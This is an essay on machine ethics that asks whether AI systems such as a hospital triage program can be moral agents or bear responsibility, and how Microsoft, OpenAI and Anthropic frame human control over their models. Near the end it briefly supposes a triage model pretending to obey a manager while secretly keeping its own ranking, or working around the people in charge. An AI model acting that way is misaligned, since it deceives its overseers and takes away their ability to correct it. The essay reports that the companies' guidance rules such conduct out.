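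Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety isn't always enough. A machine may need to reason morally if someone will be harmed unless it acts, if it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even then, it needs to do so only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A robotic triage nurse may meet these conditions, though a toaster doesn't. A more accurate triage program would miss fewer heart attacks, but accuracy wouldn't settle whether to treat someone who will probably lose a finger before someone who has a small chance of dying.

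In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) answer that machines face such choices only if people let them. A hospital can have its staff make these decisions, and a legislature can forbid robotic triage, as laws forbid selling guns to children. People are slow and make mistakes, but they can take responsibility for what they decide. Sison and Redín ask what anyone gains by handing the decision to a machine that can't take responsibility for it.

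They are right that nothing forces a hospital to use the program. But a hospital that uses any ranking program is already using it to weigh patients against each other, even if a nurse makes the final decision. The same is true of Corti, because someone must choose the level of risk at which it warns the operator, and a lower threshold catches more heart attacks but sends more ambulances to people who don't need them. Designers can fix a trade-off like this in advance, which makes the system an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. To justify an explicit one, Formosa and Ryan must also claim that no fixed rule would be good enough. That is plausible for triage, where patients arrive with combinations of needs that no one anticipated.

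None of this requires the program to be responsible. Formosa and Ryan limit most of their case to explicit ethical agents without consciousness, and they treat responsibility as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports that Beavers calls anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined" a moral agent and uses a separate term for agents that are also responsible. So engineers can keep trying to build machines that behave acceptably, whichever version of the group reply is correct.

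The hybrid version may even help the aims of machine ethics, because a good ranking can still lead to harm in a badly run hospital. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a way to study this without treating machines as agents, which he calls *structural ethics*. It looks at networks of people and things, and anything in the network that influences a moral outcome, or how people behave, is a *moral factor*. A speed bump and a pothole can both make drivers slow down, so both are moral factors, but only the speed bump is an intentional one. To find out whether a CCTV system protects people's privacy, Brey would examine its software, but also the operators, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens.

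In the emergency department, Brey would look at the program's rankings, how long the nurse has to check them, and whether only a doctor may overrule them. Changing who may overrule them might save more patients than improving the program. He holds only people responsible for the results.

Critics could say that this proves their point because it is mostly the design of organisations, and much of it is. But Brey's contrast between people and things is less sharp than it was in 2014. He says that we can argue with people, whereas we can only install, redesign or remove a speed bump. A nurse can now argue with the triage program by typing in something it has not taken into account, and it may change the order of patients. Someone has to work out which reasons should change the order and by how much, and that work is still machine ethics even if the program is only a component of the hospital.

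### Being a moral agent in its own right

If the program could be responsible in the way a company is, its makers could still achieve the most ambitious aim of machine ethics. If it is only a member of a hybrid agent, they have to give up that aim, at least in its full form. The hospital may be a moral agent, but that would not achieve the aim, because hospitals could be moral agents before computers existed.

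A defender of machine ethics could try to keep a weaker aim, which is to build machines that are moral agents but not morally responsible. Gogoshin describes a growing trend, since Floridi and Sanders, to separate moral agency from responsibility so that more things can count as moral agents. Redefining "moral agent" achieves little by itself. A better option is Semler's deontic moral agent, which can act wrongly without deserving blame. Such a machine would be more than a component of the hospital, and its makers would have achieved a good part of what they wanted, although it might also create a responsibility gap.

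Sison and Redín think better programs will not get us closer to this. A program can choose the means to a goal, but people chose the goal. It may also be an expert in one limited field, as a chess computer is, whereas a moral agent has to judge well in every part of life. And a cruel person can be as good at chess as a kind one, but in Aristotle's ethics the goal is to act well, which a bad person cannot do.

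They connect this with Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis* (making something) and *praxis* (action). A vase is no worse if the potter made it only for money, but someone who visits a sick uncle only to get into his will has not acted well. A ranking is like a vase, because the hospital can judge its quality without asking why the program produced it. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* similarly argues that a machine could behave just as a virtuous person would, and its behaviour might still reveal nothing about why it did so.

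This explains well what people give up if they settle for a program that is only part of a hospital, but it is less convincing as an argument that no program could be anything more. Sison and Redín say that a machine can't depart from its algorithm, however adaptable it is. But a learning algorithm may let a machine revise much of what it does, and whether it could also revise its goals is the question that divided Hakli and Mäkelä from their critics. The argument doesn't help people who compare machines with companies either, since a company also has a limited purpose that its founders chose.

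Brey has a more practical reason for not calling artefacts moral agents. He judges a concept by what it brings to our attention and what it hides. Calling a speed bump an agent reminds us that designers can influence how people behave, but it hides that only people deliberate about what is right and answer for what they do. Calling it a "moral factor" reminds us of the designers' influence without hiding this difference. "Moral factor" also seems the better term for a program that is only part of a hospital, unless the program turns out to have intentions and moral concepts of its own.

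### Understanding ethics better

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that building moral machines will teach us much about human morality. Experiments suggest that people's moral judgments depend on emotion, on our evolutionary past and on irrelevant details of the situation. Ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, so a machine that follows a theory won't explain their moral judgments.

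Formosa and Ryan answer that there are other things to learn, such as whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm. They also cite MedEthEx, a program Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson designed to give advice when a patient refuses treatment. It learned from experts' verdicts on particular cases and found a principle that fitted them. The principle was that a health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient any harm or deprive them of a great benefit. The Andersons say that no one had explicitly stated this principle before.

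Sison and Redín reply that people could have found the principle in some other way, and that someone can know what is right and still not do it. Both points are true, but they apply to moral philosophy as well. The second is also irrelevant to the Andersons' example, because they wanted to know what a health worker *should* do. A more serious doubt is that the program could only make explicit what the experts already thought. If the experts were too ready to overrule their patients, following the principle would lead to the same mistake.

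The hospital could learn something similar by trying to specify its triage program. It might find that two senior nurses disagree about how much waiting time should count, or that patients with loud relatives have been seen sooner. It would learn this even if it never switched the program on, so the lesson doesn't depend on who would be responsible for the rankings.

Gudmunsen hopes for much more. People can correct each other's individual biases, but not the ones all humans share, and he compares asking more people to "trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Meeting intelligent aliens would be better, but in the meantime artificial moral agents could provide a point of view that isn't human, if they had values of their own. He thinks autonomous systems that responded to *some* moral reasons would be useful even if they weren't full moral agents, although he isn't sure people would make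 good use of them.

Here it does matter whether the machine is just part of a group. The hospital wants a triage program whose rankings its staff will accept, so it will correct the program whenever the program disagrees with staff for what seem to be bad reasons. A program corrected in this way is a poor source of new ideas about who should be treated first. Language models also learned about morality from human writing, which makes them less like aliens than Gudmunsen would want. The aim of getting an independent view may therefore conflict with that of acceptable behaviour. Researchers could avoid the conflict by keeping the independent machine in a laboratory, where it can disagree with people without delaying any patient's treatment.

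### Relief from moral decisions

Suppose the new program ranks patients as well as the hospital's best nurse. Semler argues that it can still be wrong to let a machine make such decisions. Semler's example is Camilla, an executive who has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but finding it would take her a long time, and company policy allows her to delegate. She could toss a coin, which would be unfair. She could ask her assistant manager, who is good at such decisions. Or she could ask an AI system that is just as good and would pick the same person she would have picked.

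Semler thinks that Camilla may ask the assistant but not the AI system. The assistant's choice is an action, because it comes from his beliefs and intentions. The system has neither, so by asking it Camilla replaces what should have been a moral action with mere behaviour.

This matters to Fabiana, who loses her job and thinks the other employee should have lost theirs instead. If the assistant chose her unfairly, he wronged her, and she can demand an apology or compensation. If the system chose her, it harmed her without wronging her, as a gust of wind does when it knocks someone over. One might object that the system leaves her better off, because being harmed and wronged is worse than just being harmed. Semler replies that a right to a fair decision is pointless if nothing could respect or violate it. Similarly, if we never made promises, no one would ever break one, but we would lose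 something valuable.

Fabiana could still complain that Camilla shouldn't have used the system. But Semler says this complaint misidentifies the wrong, because what Fabiana objects to is being chosen. Since no moral agent chose her, the choice didn't wrong her, and she has no complaint about it.

This is hard to accept. Camilla dismissed Fabiana, even if the system picked her. If a manager dismisses people by a formula that unfairly counts sick leave against them, they can complain to the manager about their dismissal, not just about the use of a formula. Similarly, if the triage program ranks women with heart attacks too low because no one tested it on enough women, a patient can hold the people who skipped the tests responsible for her own low ranking. Semler's argument is stronger when everyone has taken proper care and the program still makes a mistake that would have been unfair if a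 nurse had made it.

On the hybrid view, if the hospital is an agent and the program is part of it, the ranking may be something the hospital did, just as typing a letter is a person's action even though their fingers have no intentions. The patient could then complain to the hospital about the ranking itself. However, Storrs-Fox requires that the hospital be able to apply its moral grasp to that particular ranking, which is hard to combine with relief. If a nurse has to think about every patient's place in the queue, the program has relieved her of very little, but if no one does, the hospital may not be culpable for the ranking.

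The hospital could compromise by letting the program handle clear cases and send close ones to a doctor. This would save a lot of time, but the old program might well have treated the woman with nausea and an aching jaw as a clear case and not sent her to a doctor.

A machine that was responsible in the way a company is could offer more relief, because it could take over a decision, as Camilla's assistant can. Semler thinks even this would have limits if the machine felt nothing. Suppose Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because she has to get home to a sick cat. It doesn't seem to matter whether the mechanic is a person or a responsible machine, as long as it considers her reasons properly. But when a commander decides whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that may kill her, Semler thinks it does matter. An unfeeling machine couldn't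 have the kind of relationship with Eleanor that a human commander could, or feel guilty if she died. Triage is like the mechanic's decision because it involves a queue, and like the commander's because lives are at stake.

People may also get worse at moral decisions if they stop making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise this worry, and add that on Aristotle's view practising moral judgment is part of a good life. Formosa and Ryan think it would be perverse to refuse a better decision-maker just so that people could go on making worse decisions. They say we can keep up our moral skills through relationships, literature and even video games. Sison and Redín doubt that these are all equally good practice. Their doubt seems reasonable for nurses, since reading novels is unlikely to keep anyone good at triage.

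Semler doesn't object to all delegation. It is fine to let a program schedule meetings, even though this involves deciding whose time matters more. It may be acceptable to let one make a serious decision if the person affected agrees, or if every option is so terrible that choosing would morally stain whoever chose. Patients in an emergency department are rarely in a position to agree, and most triage decisions don't leave only terrible options, so on this account the hospital should leave the hard ones to its staff.

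Gudmunsen's work suggests a further problem. He describes a "moral decision machine" that can respond to moral reasons, but he denies that it is responsible, because it relies on *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral view on someone else's word. The triage program may do this if it learned how to weigh patients' claims from nurses' past decisions. If the nurses then start to defer to the program, no one in the hospital is weighing those claims afresh. Each ranking could look reasonable, and it might take years for anyone to notice that the hospital was still applying retired nurses' priorities.

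### What companies ask of their models

Several developers of language models have published their views on how much moral judgment the models should exercise, and Microsoft allows them the least independence. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company's draft of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it wants a revised version to guide development from 2027.

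OpenAI gives its models more room for judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's firm limits and under human oversight, and should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgment for cases that the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. A model that learned this would be closer to one of Moor's explicit ethical agents.

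Anthropic asks for something closer to a moral character. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, the company wrote that it wants Claude to be a good and wise agent and hopes Claude will regard the document's values as its own. Claude may openly refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, but for now Anthropic wants it to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgments.

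Suppose a manager tells the triage program to move the relatives of rich donors up the queue. A model that followed Anthropic's constitution could refuse and say why, but it shouldn't pretend to obey while keeping the old order. Microsoft's draft also rules out working around the people in charge. Under OpenAI's guidance, the instruction would normally be good evidence of what the model should do, but the model would also have to consider the harm to other patients. All three companies want models to behave acceptably, and OpenAI and Anthropic clearly also want them to do some moral reasoning.

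It is much less clear that any of these companies considers a model responsible. What Microsoft and OpenAI ask for makes sense whether or not a model can deserve blame. Anthropic comes closest, because it wants Claude to take ownership of its choices and mistakes. But parents ask small children to own up to what they have done long before the children are fully to blame for it, partly because children learn to be responsible this way. Anthropic also says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status, and it accepts responsibility for its part in creating Claude.

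The companies' emphasis on human control doesn't show that they regard their models as mere tools, either. A junior doctor has to hand over a patient when the consultant tells her to. She may refuse to do something she thinks is wrong, but she may not secretly change the patient's records to stop someone else from doing it. People still think she can deserve blame, even though she has to follow these rules.
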